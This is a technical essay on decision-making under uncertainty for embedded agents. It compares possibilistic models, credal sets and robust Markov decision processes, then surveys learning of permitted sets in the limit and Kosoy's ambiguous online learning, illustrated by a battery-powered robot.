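2. Device 2 has a setting x₂ that correctly answers "Does device 1 answer no?" With this setting, Y₂ = −Y₁.
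3. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history has both settings. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible for an answer of 1 or −1.

The devices can infer each other if their settings are linked. Suppose one switch sets both devices. In one position their answers always match, and in the other they always differ. Each device can then answer both questions about the other, and no contradiction arises because x₁ and x₂ never occur together. Three devices can infer each other in a circle even when every two of them are distinguishable, as long as some combination of all three settings can't occur.

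These results are compatible with *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, whose agents form consistent predictions of each other. Wolpert's devices must give a yes-or-no answer that is certain to be right, while these Bayesian agents predict probabilities. Their reflective oracles can randomise, so an agent can correctly predict that another will cooperate with probability one half, where both yes and no would fail.

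Wolpert's second theorem also restricts the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills the glass box exactly when it expects the robot to take one box, and we can set the robot either to conform to the prediction it sees or to do the opposite. With these two settings, the robot infers the predictor's answer. If the predictor's settings are independent of the robot's, the predictor can't infer what the robot will do. When the robot does the opposite, it takes both boxes if the glass box is full and one if it is empty, so no prediction comes true. If a modeller still requires the prediction to be right, the model has no histories left for a robot set to do the opposite.

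The earlier version of the glass box avoids this because its predictor only has to foresee what the agent would do if the box were full. It correctly expects the contrary robot to take both, so it leaves the box empty. The robot then takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

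## Comparison with sets of probability distributions

Suppose that Newcomb's predictor errs with a probability of at most 1/100, and we know nothing more about its errors. As before, an agent that applies maximin to the permitted histories takes both boxes. A Bayesian model requires an exact error probability, which we don't have, but we can instead use the set of all error probabilities from 0 to 1/100. The lowest expected payoff is then $990,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so an agent that maximizes its lowest expected payoff takes one box.

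This agent uses a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" that it contains every distribution its members come arbitrarily close to. The *lower expectation* of a payoff f is the smallest expected value that any distribution P in the credal set C gives it:

E̲(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(x) f(x).

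Adding mixtures to a set of distributions doesn't change the lower expectation, because the expected value under a mixture lies between the expected values under its parts.

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and choice built on sets of probability distributions. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes the decision rule as maximising the lower expectation, as if an adversary chose a distribution from the set.

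### From permitted sets to credal sets and back

Let S be a finite set of permitted outcomes, and let Δ(S) be the credal set of all distributions that give S a probability of 1. The lower expectation of a payoff function f over Δ(S) is the minimum of f over S, because no distribution on S can have an expected payoff below that of the worst outcome, and the distribution that puts all its probability on the worst outcome reaches that minimum. So an agent that uses maximin on S makes the same choices as one that maximises the lower expectation over Δ(S).

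Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory of imprecise probability, calls this the *vacuous* case, because the only information in Δ(S) is that the outcome is in S. Kosoy and Appel call such a set *sharp*. The uniform distribution is just one of many members of Δ(S), so a vacuous credal set differs from a uniform prior in the same way that a possibilistic model does.

The translation also preserves intersection and the composition of steps. A distribution is in both Δ(S) and Δ(T) exactly when it is in Δ(S ∩ T). Taking two steps with sets and then allowing all distributions on the result gives the same credal set as allowing all distributions at each step. Possibilistic models are therefore a special case of credal ones.

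We convert a credal set to a permitted set by taking its *support*, which contains every outcome that at least one of its distributions gives a probability above 0. The support of Δ(S) is S, so converting a permitted set to a credal set and back returns the original set, but most credal sets change when converted to a permitted set and back. For example, let q be the probability that a work step uses 2 units of charge. "q is 0.01", "q is 0.5" and "q is between 0.005 and 0.02" all have the same support, since both amounts of charge are possible in each case. Converting this support back to a credal set allows every q from 0 to 1.

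If the robot works at (field, 4), its expected charge afterwards is 3 − q. With q between 0.005 and 0.02, the lower expectation is 2.98, but the round trip reduces it to 2. The round trip can never raise a lower expectation, because it only adds distributions. Some of these, such as q = 1, give a permitted outcome zero probability, so the positive probabilities that the argument for retrying relied on are no longer guaranteed.

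Many credal sets lie between a single distribution and the vacuous case. We have already used one to keep the possibility of lightning from determining every choice. We averaged the worst outcomes under two hypotheses, giving weight p to the one that rules out lightning and 1 − p to the one that permits it. This average is the lower expectation over all distributions in which lightning has a probability of at most 1 − p.

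### Ten trips to the field

We can compare the models on a longer task, in which the battery robot starts at the dock with a full battery and makes up to ten trips to the field, recharging after each. A *cautious* controller works once per trip and always gets home, so it produces 10 units of output. A *bold* controller works a second time if the first job used only 1 unit of charge.

For the bold controller, a trip can go three ways.

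| First job uses | Second job uses | Output | Probability | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (no second job) | 1 | q | home with 1 unit |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | (1 − q)² | home with 1 unit |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | q(1 − q) | battery flat, no more trips |

Here we assume that q is the same for every job and that the jobs are independent. The expected output of a trip is then q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q, and the trip ends the robot's career with probability d = q(1 − q). The robot begins its first trip with probability 1, its second with probability 1 − d, its third with probability (1 − d)², and so on. Adding up the ten trips gives an expected output of

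(2 − q)(1 − (1 − d)¹⁰)/d.

When q is 0 or 1, d is 0 and this formula doesn't apply. The robot then completes all ten trips and produces 20 or 10 units.

| What we know about the cost of a job | Lowest expected output of the bold controller |
|---|---|
| q = 0.01 | 19.0 |
| q = 0.5 | 5.7 |
| q is fixed, between 0.005 and 0.02 | 18.1 |
| q is fixed, between 0 and 0.17 | 10.1 |
| q may change from job to job, between 0 and 0.17 | 9.9 |
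| q is fixed but wholly unknown | 5.5 |
| each job may use 1 or 2 units | 2 |

In the last row's worst history, the first job uses 1 unit and the second uses 2. The robot produces 2 units on its first trip and never leaves again. A possibilistic model that permits both amounts at every step gives this figure, and maximin ranks the cautious controller well ahead.

A robot that knows that q is fixed and at most 0.17 should be bold if it maximises the lower expectation. The main advantage of credal sets is that they can use a rough bound on a probability, which is often all that anyone has. A possibilistic model can't use such a bound. Replacing it with a limit on the number of jobs that use 2 units doesn't help, because if even one job may use 2 units, it may be the second job of the first trip, and the minimum is still 2.

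A possibilistic model does better when every job must use the same amount, as in fixed weather. The history set then contains one history of 1s and one of 2s, and the bold controller produces 20 units in the first and 10 in the second. The bold controller never does worse than the cautious one. Its worst case is 10 units if the amount is fixed, 5.5 if only the probability of each amount is fixed, and 2 if neither is fixed. A history set can express the first and third of these assumptions but not the second, because any q strictly between 0 and 1 permits every sequence of amounts.

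Filan asked Kosoy why an agent shouldn't just average over the possible values of q. Kosoy answered that any average leads back to the Bayesian setting, where guarantees cover only environments that match the prior. With a credal set, the agent is guaranteed at least the lower expectation, whichever environment in the set is the true one. Suppose we know only that q is at most 0.3. If we treat all these values as equally likely, the bold controller averages about 11.7 units, so the robot chooses it. But if q is actually 0.3, the robot can expect only 7.3. If the robot uses the lower expectation instead, it acts cautiously and is guaranteed 10, though the bold controller would have produced almost 16 if q is actually 0.05.

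### Fixed and changing probabilities

In the table, the lowest expected output falls from 10.1 to 9.9 when q may change from job to job within the same range. This small drop reverses which controller is chosen, because the cautious controller guarantees an output of 10.

We can see where the loss comes from by imagining an adversary who picks the probabilities. The bold robot runs out of charge when a first job that uses little charge leads it to take a second that uses a lot. While many trips remain, the adversary would like q to be 0 for first jobs and 0.17 for second jobs. If q has to be the same for both, the adversary must compromise, and its best choice when q is wholly unknown is about 0.61. If q can differ between jobs, the adversary picks 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and the robot runs out of charge after one trip.

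For q between 0.005 and 0.02, the lower expectation is 18.1 whether or not q can change. An expensive first job sends the robot home early, so it loses one unit of output but avoids a second job that might strand it. When the chance of stranding is at most 0.02, avoiding that risk makes up for the lost unit only if the robot could expect more than 50 units from later trips. It can't expect that much over ten trips, so the expectation is lowest when q is 0.02 for both jobs. In this range, whether q can change matters only if the robot plans 36 trips or more.

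Researchers study such problems as *robust Markov decision processes*, in which the planner knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and maximises the worst-case expected payoff. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls a set *s-rectangular* if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state. An adversary who picks the worst probabilities can then choose those for leaving one state without restricting its choice at any other. The set with one fixed q isn't s-rectangular, because the same q applies to work at (field, 4) and at (field, 3). Grand-Clément gives an example with the same structure, in which one parameter controls the transitions out of two states and the adversary would prefer it to be 1 in one state and 0 in the other.

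*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the adversary picks the worst probabilities for each state and action independently of its other choices. An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows how much these assumptions matter. Two tracks leave the dock, one to a good field where the robot produces 1 unit per trip, and the other to a bad field where it produces nothing. The robot doesn't know which is which, and it makes ten trips.

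- If the tracks never change, the robot can toss a coin on the first trip and then use what it has learned. It can expect 9.5 units.
- If someone may swap the tracks before every trip, what it learned is useless. By tossing a coin each time, it can still expect 5 units.
- If the adversary chooses separately for each track, both may lead to the bad field, and the robot can't count on anything.

Grand-Clément proves a general result behind the second case. If the adversary can choose new probabilities at each step after seeing the current state, only the range of probabilities at each state matters. Links between the probabilities at different states have no effect, so the original set is equivalent to the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The planner then gains nothing from remembering the past.

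Every transition relation is rectangular in this sense, because it lists the permitted successors of each state separately and any of them may follow on any visit. This is why leaving out the fixed weather added impossible histories. If q is really fixed, allowing it to change from job to job is the same mistake with distributions. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) calls rectangular sets "quite conservative" because they allow no relations between the transition probabilities of different states.

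### When new information reverses a plan

An agent can decide in advance what to do after each possible observation, or it can wait for the observation before deciding. If it uses a permitted set and maximin, the two methods agree up to ties.

Let S be the set of permitted histories and S_o the part of it that fits observation o. A plan assigns an act to each observation, and its worst outcome over S is the worst of its outcomes across all the sets S_o. So no plan has a better worst outcome than the one that picks, for each o, the act whose worst outcome in S_o is best. The agent would pick the same act if it waited to see o before choosing.

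Ties arise because the robot compares plans in advance only by their worst outcomes. Suppose it can guarantee only 1 unit of output if its gauge reads "low", but can choose between an act that guarantees 2 units and one that guarantees 3 if the gauge reads "fine". Before looking, it is indifferent between a plan that guarantees 2 after "fine" and one that guarantees 3, since the worst outcome of both is 1. After seeing "fine", it prefers the act that guarantees 3, and switching to that act leaves the original plan's worst outcome at 1.

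This argument also works for history sets that no transition relation can express, as long as the agent remembers its observations. But it assumes that the permitted histories don't depend on the plan. This assumption fails for the glass box, because the predictor fills it only for agents that won't take the open box.

Credal sets don't generally have this property. Suppose the weather is dry or wet with a known probability of 1/2 each. A lamp at the dock shows green in one kind of weather and red in the other, but the robot doesn't know which colour means dry. Let y be the probability that green means dry. The meaning of the colours is independent of the weather, and y could be anything from 0 to 1. Going out yields 10 units in dry weather and none in wet, while staying in for repairs yields 4 units.

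Before looking at the lamp, the robot calculates that going out has an expected yield of 5 for every y, so it plans to go out whatever the lamp shows. Then it sees green. If it updates every distribution in its credal set by Bayes' rule, the probability of dry weather becomes y, which may be 0. The lower expectation of going out falls from 5 to 0, and the robot stays in. Red would have made the probability 1 − y, with the same result. The probability of dry weather was exactly 1/2 before the robot looked, but after either colour it can be anything from 0 to 1, which statisticians call *dilation*. The robot would give up some output to avoid seeing the lamp.

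A possibilistic robot never changes its plan here. Going out might yield nothing, as far as it can tell both before and after it sees the lamp, so it always stays in and gets 4. Its plans are consistent because it never uses the information that the weather is dry half the time.

We can make a credal set consistent by making it rectangular with respect to the observations, which means adding every distribution that combines a permitted probability for each colour with any permitted probability of dry weather given that colour. For the lamp, the enlarged set includes distributions in which dry weather has probability 0 after both green and red, so going out has a lower expectation of 0 from the start and the robot again stays in. The enlarged set no longer implies that dry weather has a probability of 1/2. A vacuous set Δ(S) already contains all such combinations, so it does not need to be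 enlarged.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* credits the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider with introducing s-rectangularity in 2003. They were concerned with this consistency over time, so planners and decision theorists arrived at much the same condition.

Another repair keeps the credal set and changes how it is updated. In her conversation with Filan, Kosoy says that she and Appel formulated such a rule in new mathematical terms, but that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already found an equivalent one. For each distribution, the agent keeps the probabilities of the histories that fit the observation, without scaling them up to sum to 1, and the payoff it expected from the observations that didn't occur.

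Suppose the robot sees green and had planned to go out after red. The red branch contributes an expected 5(1 − y) units. Going out now contributes 5y, for a total of 5. Staying in contributes 4 × 1/2 = 2, for a total of 2 + 5(1 − y), which falls to 2 when y = 1. So the robot goes out, as planned. It can do this only because it remembers what it would have done, and what it would have got, if the lamp had been red. Otherwise, it would follow a policy that it knew in advance to be worse. Still, remembering this is a real burden for an agent with little memory, and it may seem odd to let red matter after seeing green.

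### Combining open choices with chance

In some worlds, some steps happen by chance, and for others we know only what is permitted. A model of such a world needs a rule for following one kind of step with the other. We combine sets by taking unions and distributions by taking weighted averages, but Varacca and Winskel prove in *Distributing probability over nondeterminism* that no rule of the standard kind combines these two operations.

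The difficulty arises when the set of available options is chosen at random. To combine this with later steps, we have to turn a distribution over sets into a set of distributions. Computer scientists call a systematic way of doing this a *distributive law* if it meets certain conditions. It must give the same result whether we rename outcomes before or after applying it. If only one set is possible, it must return one distribution for each member of that set, giving that member probability 1. If every set has only one member, it must return only the ordinary distribution over those members.

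Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the permitted outcomes are {a, b} or {c, d}, and let R be the non-empty set of distributions that the law returns.

1. Rename c as a, and d as b. The coin now picks {a, b} either way, so the law must return "certainly a" and "certainly b". Before the renaming, each distribution in R therefore had all its probability on {a, c} or all of it on {b, d}.
2. Rename c as b, and d as a, instead. By the same argument, each distribution in R has all its probability on {a, d} or all of it on {b, c}.
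3. Together, these mean that each distribution in R puts all its probability on a single outcome.
4. Now rename b as a, and d as c. The coin picks {a} or {c}, so the law must return the distribution with a probability of 1/2 for each. But renaming can't turn a distribution on a single outcome into one on two outcomes, so no such law exists.

The conflict comes from coin tosses that don't change the available options. If heads and tails both leave the choice {a, b}, we would like to ignore the toss. But if whoever makes the choice can see the coin, they can choose a after heads and b after tails, which gives an even mixture of a and b. A set that contains only "certainly a" and "certainly b" doesn't include this mixture.

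We can fix this by requiring the sets to be convex, so that they already contain the mixtures. *noDice* (2026) describes a programming language with both chance and open choices. In this language, an open choice between true and false stands for the set of all distributions over the two, which is the vacuous credal set.

*Monads and Quantitative Equational Theories for Nondeterminism and Probability* (2020) gives the rule for combining convex sets of distributions. We pick a distribution ξ from the first set and, for each outcome x, a distribution h(x) from the set that describes what can follow x. The combined set contains the averages Σ ξ(x)h(x) for all possible picks.

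Because the rule picks h(x) separately for each x, it builds rectangular sets. For example, suppose q is between 0.005 and 0.02. If we use this rule to combine the first and second jobs of a bold trip, the chance of ending with a flat battery is between 0.49 and 1.99 percent. If q has to be the same for both jobs, the chance is between 0.4975 and 1.96 percent. To keep q fixed, we have to put it into the state as a hidden quantity that never changes, as we did with the weather.

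Varacca and Winskel prefer a different fix, which records which random branch led to each outcome, so a coin toss between two identical options no longer counts as the same as no toss. Their version fits a world in which whatever settles the open choices can't randomise. Convex sets cover both that case and the case in which it can, so they seem safer for an agent that knows nothing about how its surroundings settle these choices.

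### The cost of each model

For a work step with two outcomes, a possibilistic model only lists the outcomes, while a Bayesian model also needs the probability of one of them. A credal model needs lower and upper bounds on that probability, and we also have to decide whether the probability is fixed and whether the jobs are independent. These choices can matter as much as the bounds.

The bounds require evidence, though not necessarily much. If q were 0.17 or more, 17 cheap jobs in a row would have a probability below 5 percent, so a robot that has seen 17 cheap jobs and no expensive ones has some reason to be bold. To support a bound of 0.02 at the same level, it would need to see 149 cheap jobs in a row. Grand-Clément notes that if a method for building the set from data captures the true probabilities 95 percent of the time, then the policy's worst-case guarantee holds at least 95 percent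 of the time. All these figures assume that q is fixed and the jobs are independent, so the bound may be false if conditions change, for example if it starts to rain after the seventeenth job.

An agent also has to store its model and its beliefs. A belief set over the battery robot's 12 combinations of place and charge takes 12 bits. A credal set over the same 12 combinations is a shape in 11 dimensions that can have any number of corners, so storing it by its corners can take any amount of memory.

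Finding the worst case is easy for a transition relation, since we can work backwards and take the smallest value among each state's successors. With a rectangular credal set we do almost the same, but look for the worst distribution in each state's set. If the set is a range of probabilities, the worst distribution is always at one end of the range. Grand-Clément treats the adversary as a second planner who chooses a distribution at each state, so the standard algorithms for ordinary decision processes apply to the adversary too. The exact solution can still involve irrational probabilities. In one of his examples, with two states and two actions, the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

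Without rectangularity, the worst case needn't be at either end of a range, as the value of 0.61 showed. In general, even calculating the worst case of a *given* policy is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on all large problems. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors, uses a traveller who moves between places along one-way roads and earns something only at home. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road so as to keep the traveller away from home for as long as possible. The probabilities must add up to 1 both for the roads out of each place and for the roads into it. The adversary can reach a certain lowest payoff only if some round trip visits every place exactly once, and deciding whether a road network has such a trip is known to be NP-hard.

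Possibilistic models have the same difficulty. If we add to a transition relation the constraint that a history must visit every state once before it repeats any, deciding whether any history is permitted becomes the same problem. Both cases are hard because distant steps are linked, and a transition relation is easy to work with because it has no such links. A modeller who knows that q is fixed can choose between a harder calculation and a rectangular model that is easier to solve but too pessimistic. Over ten trips, with q between 0.005 and 0.02, the rectangular model loses nothing. With q wholly unknown, it lowers the bold controller's guarantee from 5.5 units to 2, though the robot should be cautious in either case.

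## Learning which transitions are permitted

Observed transitions can refute a rule only if it forbids one of them, so they can't refute a rule whose only error is permitting too much. For example, each of the battery robot's work steps uses 1 or 2 units of charge. Suppose the robot has to learn this from its own work steps, and starts with three candidate rules, {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. A step that uses 1 unit eliminates nothing, and a step that uses 2 eliminates {1}. But no step ever eliminates {1, 2, 3}, because that rule permits everything the true rule {1, 2} permits.

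Repetition doesn't help, for the same reason it didn't help with the gauge readings. The candidate rules don't specify how often each cost occurs, so even a thousand steps without a cost of 3 aren't evidence against {1, 2, 3}.

The robot can still make a sensible guess by always choosing the smallest candidate that fits. It then changes its guess at most twice, and if every permitted amount eventually occurs, it ends up with the true rule. It can never confirm that the rule is true, since the next step might use 3 units.

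### Identifying a rule from examples

With infinitely many candidates, even this modest success can be impossible. Mark Gold showed this in 1967 for languages, which he treated as sets of strings. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) notes that one of his aims was to model how children acquire language.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes Gold's setting as a game. An adversary secretly picks a set from a known list and shows its members one at a time. It may repeat members but must show each one at least once. After each example, the learner guesses a set from the list. The learner *identifies the set in the limit* if its guesses are correct from some point on. The learner sees only members of the set and is never told whether a guess is right.

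Gold proved that no learner can identify every set in a class that contains all finite sets and at least one infinite set. For example, suppose a work step could use any whole number of units from 1 upwards. The candidates for the set of permitted amounts are every non-empty finite set of these numbers and the set of all of them.

1. The adversary shows a cost of 1 again and again until the learner guesses {1}. The learner has to do so eventually, because otherwise it would fail if {1} were the true rule.
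2. The adversary then shows a 2 and repeats it until the learner guesses {1, 2}. It continues in the same way with 3, 4 and so on.
3. Every cost eventually appears, so the examples fit the rule that permits every cost. But the learner has guessed a finite set infinitely often, so its guesses never settle on this rule.

The argument places no limit on the learner's computing power.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when identification is possible. Each set L on the list needs a *tell-tale*, a finite subset T of L such that no set on the list contains T and lies strictly inside L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without the risk that a smaller candidate is the true one. The three rules we started with meet this condition. For example, {3} is a tell-tale for {1, 2, 3}, because no smaller candidate contains 3. In Gold's class, the rule that permits every cost has no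 tell-tale, because any finite set of costs is a smaller candidate.

If every set has a tell-tale, the learner can guess the first set on the list that fits the examples and whose tell-tale has already appeared. The true set K eventually meets both requirements. Suppose a different set L comes earlier on the list and fits all the examples forever. Then K lies strictly inside L. If L's tell-tale ever appeared, K would contain it, which the definition of a tell-tale rules out. So the learner never guesses L. Every other earlier set eventually fails to fit an example, so the learner settles on K. A computer program also needs a way to list the tell-tales.

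Every finite list of candidate rules meets Angluin's condition, so a robot with such a list can identify the true rule in the limit. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that no fixed number of examples is enough, even with two candidates. If the candidates are {1} and {1, 2}, the adversary can show a million 1s before the first 2.

### Producing permitted examples

Kleinberg and Mullainathan change the task. After each example, the learner has to produce a string it hasn't seen, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the true set. They call this *generation in the limit* and prove that one algorithm can succeed for every countable list of infinite sets, including lists on which identification is impossible.

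Suppose the candidates are all evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers, some with a starting point and some infinite in both directions. No learner can identify all of these, because finitely many numbers can't show whether a sequence has a starting point. But once a learner has seen 10 and 14, it can infer that 18, 22 and so on also belong to the true sequence, whichever one it is.

This learner produces only numbers that belong to *every* candidate that still fits. On other lists, the candidates that fit may share nothing except the examples already shown. The learner could instead use the first candidate on the list that fits, but this can fail when an earlier candidate permits too much. If "all whole numbers" comes before "even numbers" and the true set is the even numbers, the learner never moves past "all whole numbers" and may produce odd numbers forever.

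Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a candidate *critical* if it fits the examples and is contained in every earlier candidate that also fits. At step t, their learner produces a new member of the last critical candidate among the first t.

To see why this works, let K be the true set. If a candidate earlier than K is missing a member of K, the adversary eventually shows that member, which eliminates the candidate. Once all such candidates are gone, every earlier candidate that still fits contains K, so K is critical. Any later critical candidate must be a subset of K. So once the learner's search has reached K, the last critical candidate is either K or a subset of it, though the learner never finds out which.

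The subsets may keep shrinking, so the learner may produce only a narrow part of K. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that, for most lists of candidates, a large class of generators can't eventually cover everything in K that they haven't seen, even if the examples are random draws from a distribution whose support is K. Full coverage becomes possible for every countable list if the learner also sees examples that don't belong to K. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) describes the strongest version of this coverage requirement as being as hard as identification.

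Covering part of K is easier than covering all of it. *Lower density* is roughly the smallest share of K that the generator covers in the long run, counting along a fixed ordering of K. The original algorithm can have a lower density of 0, according to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026). *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Fan Wei with the first guarantee above 0, which was 1/8. Later work raised the guarantee to 1/2 for every countable list, and no algorithm can guarantee more.

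The examples can also include strings from outside K, and these errors may continue forever. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites a result that generation then remains possible for all countable lists exactly when the proportion of wrong examples tends to 0.

In these results, a generator eventually produces only strings from the permitted set, but a cautious planner has to guard against everything in that set. A robot that can reliably list amounts of energy a work step might use may still miss the amount that would drain its battery.

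### Predicting a set of outcomes

In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy studies learners that predict sets. A situation x comes up, which might be the current state or everything that has happened so far. The learner predicts a set α of outcomes and then sees the actual outcome y. A hypothesis h assigns to each situation x a set h(x) of permitted outcomes, and the true hypothesis is h\*. The prediction is correct if

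y ∈ α ⊆ h\*(x).

The prediction has to include what happens and exclude everything the true hypothesis forbids. Kosoy calls a violation of the first requirement an *overconfidence mistake* and a violation of the second an *underconfidence mistake*. If the true set for a work step is {1, 2}, the possible results are as follows.

| Prediction | The step uses 1 unit | The step uses 2 units |
|---|---|---|
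| {1} | correct | overconfidence |
| {1, 2} | correct | correct |
| {1, 2, 3} | underconfidence | underconfidence |
| {1, 3} | underconfidence | both mistakes |

The learner notices overconfidence mistakes, because it sees an outcome that it had excluded. Nobody tells it about underconfidence mistakes.

Kosoy gives the example of a car, where we may want to learn what physics and the car's design allow it to do next without assuming anything about the driver. We could try to learn probabilities instead, but she points out that their meaning isn't always clear when the process keeps changing, and that they may be much harder to learn than the permitted sets.

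#### Three rates of mistakes

Kosoy asks how many mistakes the best learner makes in N rounds if the situations and outcomes are as unfavourable as the true hypothesis allows. She proves that when the number of possible outcomes is finite, the number of mistakes must, up to logarithmic factors, stay below a constant, grow like √N, or equal N.

The three candidate rules for work costs are an example of the first kind. A robot that always predicts the smallest candidate that fits what it has seen makes at most two mistakes, one when it first sees a 2 and one when it first sees a 3. Its predictions always lie inside the true set, so it is never underconfident. In general, a learner with a finite class of n hypotheses makes at most n − 1 mistakes.

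In a finite world, the number of mistakes also has a constant bound, even if the learner starts with no idea which transitions are permitted. For the 12 combinations of place and charge, Kosoy's general bound is 12 × 12 = 144 mistakes. A learner that predicts only the transitions it has already seen from the current state makes at most 26 mistakes, because it is wrong only the first time it meets each permitted transition.

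At the other extreme, the robot might work in a new field every day, where the rule is either {1} or {1, 2} regardless of the rules in other fields. If the robot predicts {1}, the step may use 2 units. If it predicts {1, 2}, the step may use 1 unit and the field's true rule may be {1}. The robot can therefore be wrong every day.

#### Why √N is possible

Kosoy's Example 6 falls between these extremes. In the robot version, there are infinitely many numbered fields. Work may use 1 or 2 units in any field except one special field, where it always uses 1. The robot doesn't know which field is special, and it may visit the fields in any order.

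Predicting {1, 2} is correct everywhere except in the special field, where it is an underconfidence mistake on every visit. The robot can't detect the mistake, because steps there always use 1 unit, and steps in any other field may also use 1 unit. Predicting {1} is correct in the special field but may be an overconfidence mistake elsewhere.

A good strategy is to predict {1, 2} on the first m visits to each field. If no step in a field has used 2 units by then, the robot switches to {1} there. If a step in that field ever uses 2 units, the robot predicts {1, 2} there from then on. Only one field is special, so the robot makes at most m underconfidence mistakes. Each overconfidence mistake happens in a different field and requires at least m + 1 visits to it, so there are at most N/(m + 1) of them. With 10,000 work steps and m = 99, the total is at most 99 + 100 = 199. With a million steps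 and m = 999, it is at most 1,999, so the maximum share of mistakes falls from about 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

No strategy does much better. Suppose an adversary sends the robot to one field after another, up to n times each. If the robot ever leaves an outcome out of its prediction, that outcome occurs, and the adversary moves on to the next field. If the robot predicts {1, 2} on all n visits to some field, every step there uses 1 unit and the field turns out to be special, so the robot has made n underconfidence mistakes. If no field gets {1, 2} on all n visits, the robot makes at least one mistake in each of n fields. Either way, it makes at least n mistakes in n² steps, or 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps when n is 100.

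If the robot learned the true set after every step, it would make at most one mistake by predicting {1, 2} in each new field and remembering what it learned. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compares three kinds of feedback, where the learner finds out the whole set of acceptable answers, only whether its own answer was a mistake, or not even that.

#### How to tell which rate applies

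Two numbers determine which rate a class has. The *ambiguous Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force under Kosoy's rules, however long the game lasts. The *Littlestone dimension*, a standard measure in learning theory, is here the largest number the adversary can force if the learner sees the whole permitted set after each round.

| Ambiguous dimension | Littlestone dimension | Mistakes in N rounds |
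|---|---|---|
| finite | finite | constant |
| infinite | finite | about √N |
| infinite | infinite | N |

Kosoy proves that if an adversary can force arbitrarily many mistakes, it can force n of them within n² rounds. The worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds therefore either stays bounded or grows at least as fast as √N, so no class has a number of mistakes that grows like log N.

*The Complexity of Sequential Prediction in Dynamical Systems* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2024) proves that, by contrast, every growth rate is possible when learning a deterministic world, in which each state fixes the next. In that setting, the outcome of one round is the situation in the next, so an adversary can't choose the order of situations freely. A robot learning a transition relation is in a similar position. Kosoy's upper bounds still apply to it, but the worst case behind her lower bounds may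 never arise.

#### Favouring tighter rules without refuting the others

Kosoy achieves the √N rate by weighting the hypotheses. The learner discards each hypothesis that the observations refute. For each round in which it predicted something that a remaining hypothesis forbids, it multiplies that hypothesis's weight by a number slightly above 1. It then predicts only the outcomes permitted by hypotheses with a large enough share of the total weight.

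Suppose there are 100 fields, one of them special, and the multiplier is 1.1. The required share is then 11/12. On the robot's first visit to field 7, 99 of the 100 hypotheses permit a step there to use 2 units, so the robot predicts {1, 2}. Each time it predicts {1, 2} in field 7 and the step uses 1 unit, the hypothesis that field 7 is special gains weight. After 24 such visits, that hypothesis has a weight of about 9.8 and the other 99 have less than 11/12 of the total, so the robot starts to predict {1}, even though no observation has refuted the more permissive hypotheses. If a step in field 7 later uses 2 units, the robot discards the hypothesis that field 7 is special.

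#### Why the true set need never be found

A prediction must include what happens and exclude anything that isn't permitted, but it needn't include everything that is permitted. If the true rule is {1, 2, 3} but no step ever uses 3 units, a robot that predicts {1, 2} is correct every time. Kosoy says that no learner can be sure of converging to the true set, because the adversary may never choose some of its members.

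Her bounds also hold for every hypothesis in the class that fits the observations, not just one designated as true. If every work step uses 1 or 2 units, the observations fit both {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, so the learner makes few mistakes judged by either rule. Under the tighter rule, predicting that 3 is possible is an underconfidence mistake, so the learner can't keep including 3 in its predictions.

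The class also only has to contain a rule that the world obeys, even a crude one, rather than an exact description of the world. This is a much weaker condition than the realizability that AIXI requires, and an agent smaller than its world has a better chance of meeting it. But if the world breaks every rule in the class, Kosoy's bounds no longer apply. She says preliminary attempts to cover this case suggest the classical methods don't work.

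### Predicting one permitted outcome

*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) uses a weaker criterion. The learner predicts a single outcome ŷ, which is correct if it belongs to h\*(x), even if a different outcome occurs. The learner still sees only the actual outcome y, so it usually doesn't know whether its prediction was correct. Kosoy calls this *multivalued online learning*. The setting and its algorithm come from *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi et al., 2025), in which a learner sees one correct answer to each question, although there may be several.

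Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 1. The learner adds up the weights of the hypotheses that permit each outcome and predicts the outcome with the highest total. After seeing the actual outcome y, it removes every hypothesis that forbids y, then doubles the weight of each remaining hypothesis that forbids the learner's prediction ŷ. With H hypotheses, the learner makes at most log₂ H mistakes.

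1. Let a be the weight of the hypotheses that permit ŷ but not y, and b the weight of those that permit y but not ŷ. Since the learner chose ŷ, a is at least as large as b.
2. The update removes the weight a and adds another b, so the total weight never rises above its starting value of H.
3. The learner never removes the true hypothesis, whose weight doubles exactly when the learner makes a mistake. After m mistakes this weight is 2ᵐ, which can't exceed H. So m is at most log₂ H.

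For 1,024 hypotheses this means at most 10 mistakes. If each hypothesis is that a different one of 1,024 fields is special, an adversary can force 1,023 mistakes under the stricter criterion in about a million steps. Under the weaker criterion, a robot that always predicts "1 unit" makes no mistakes, because 1 unit is permitted in every field, but it learns nothing about where work might use 2 units.

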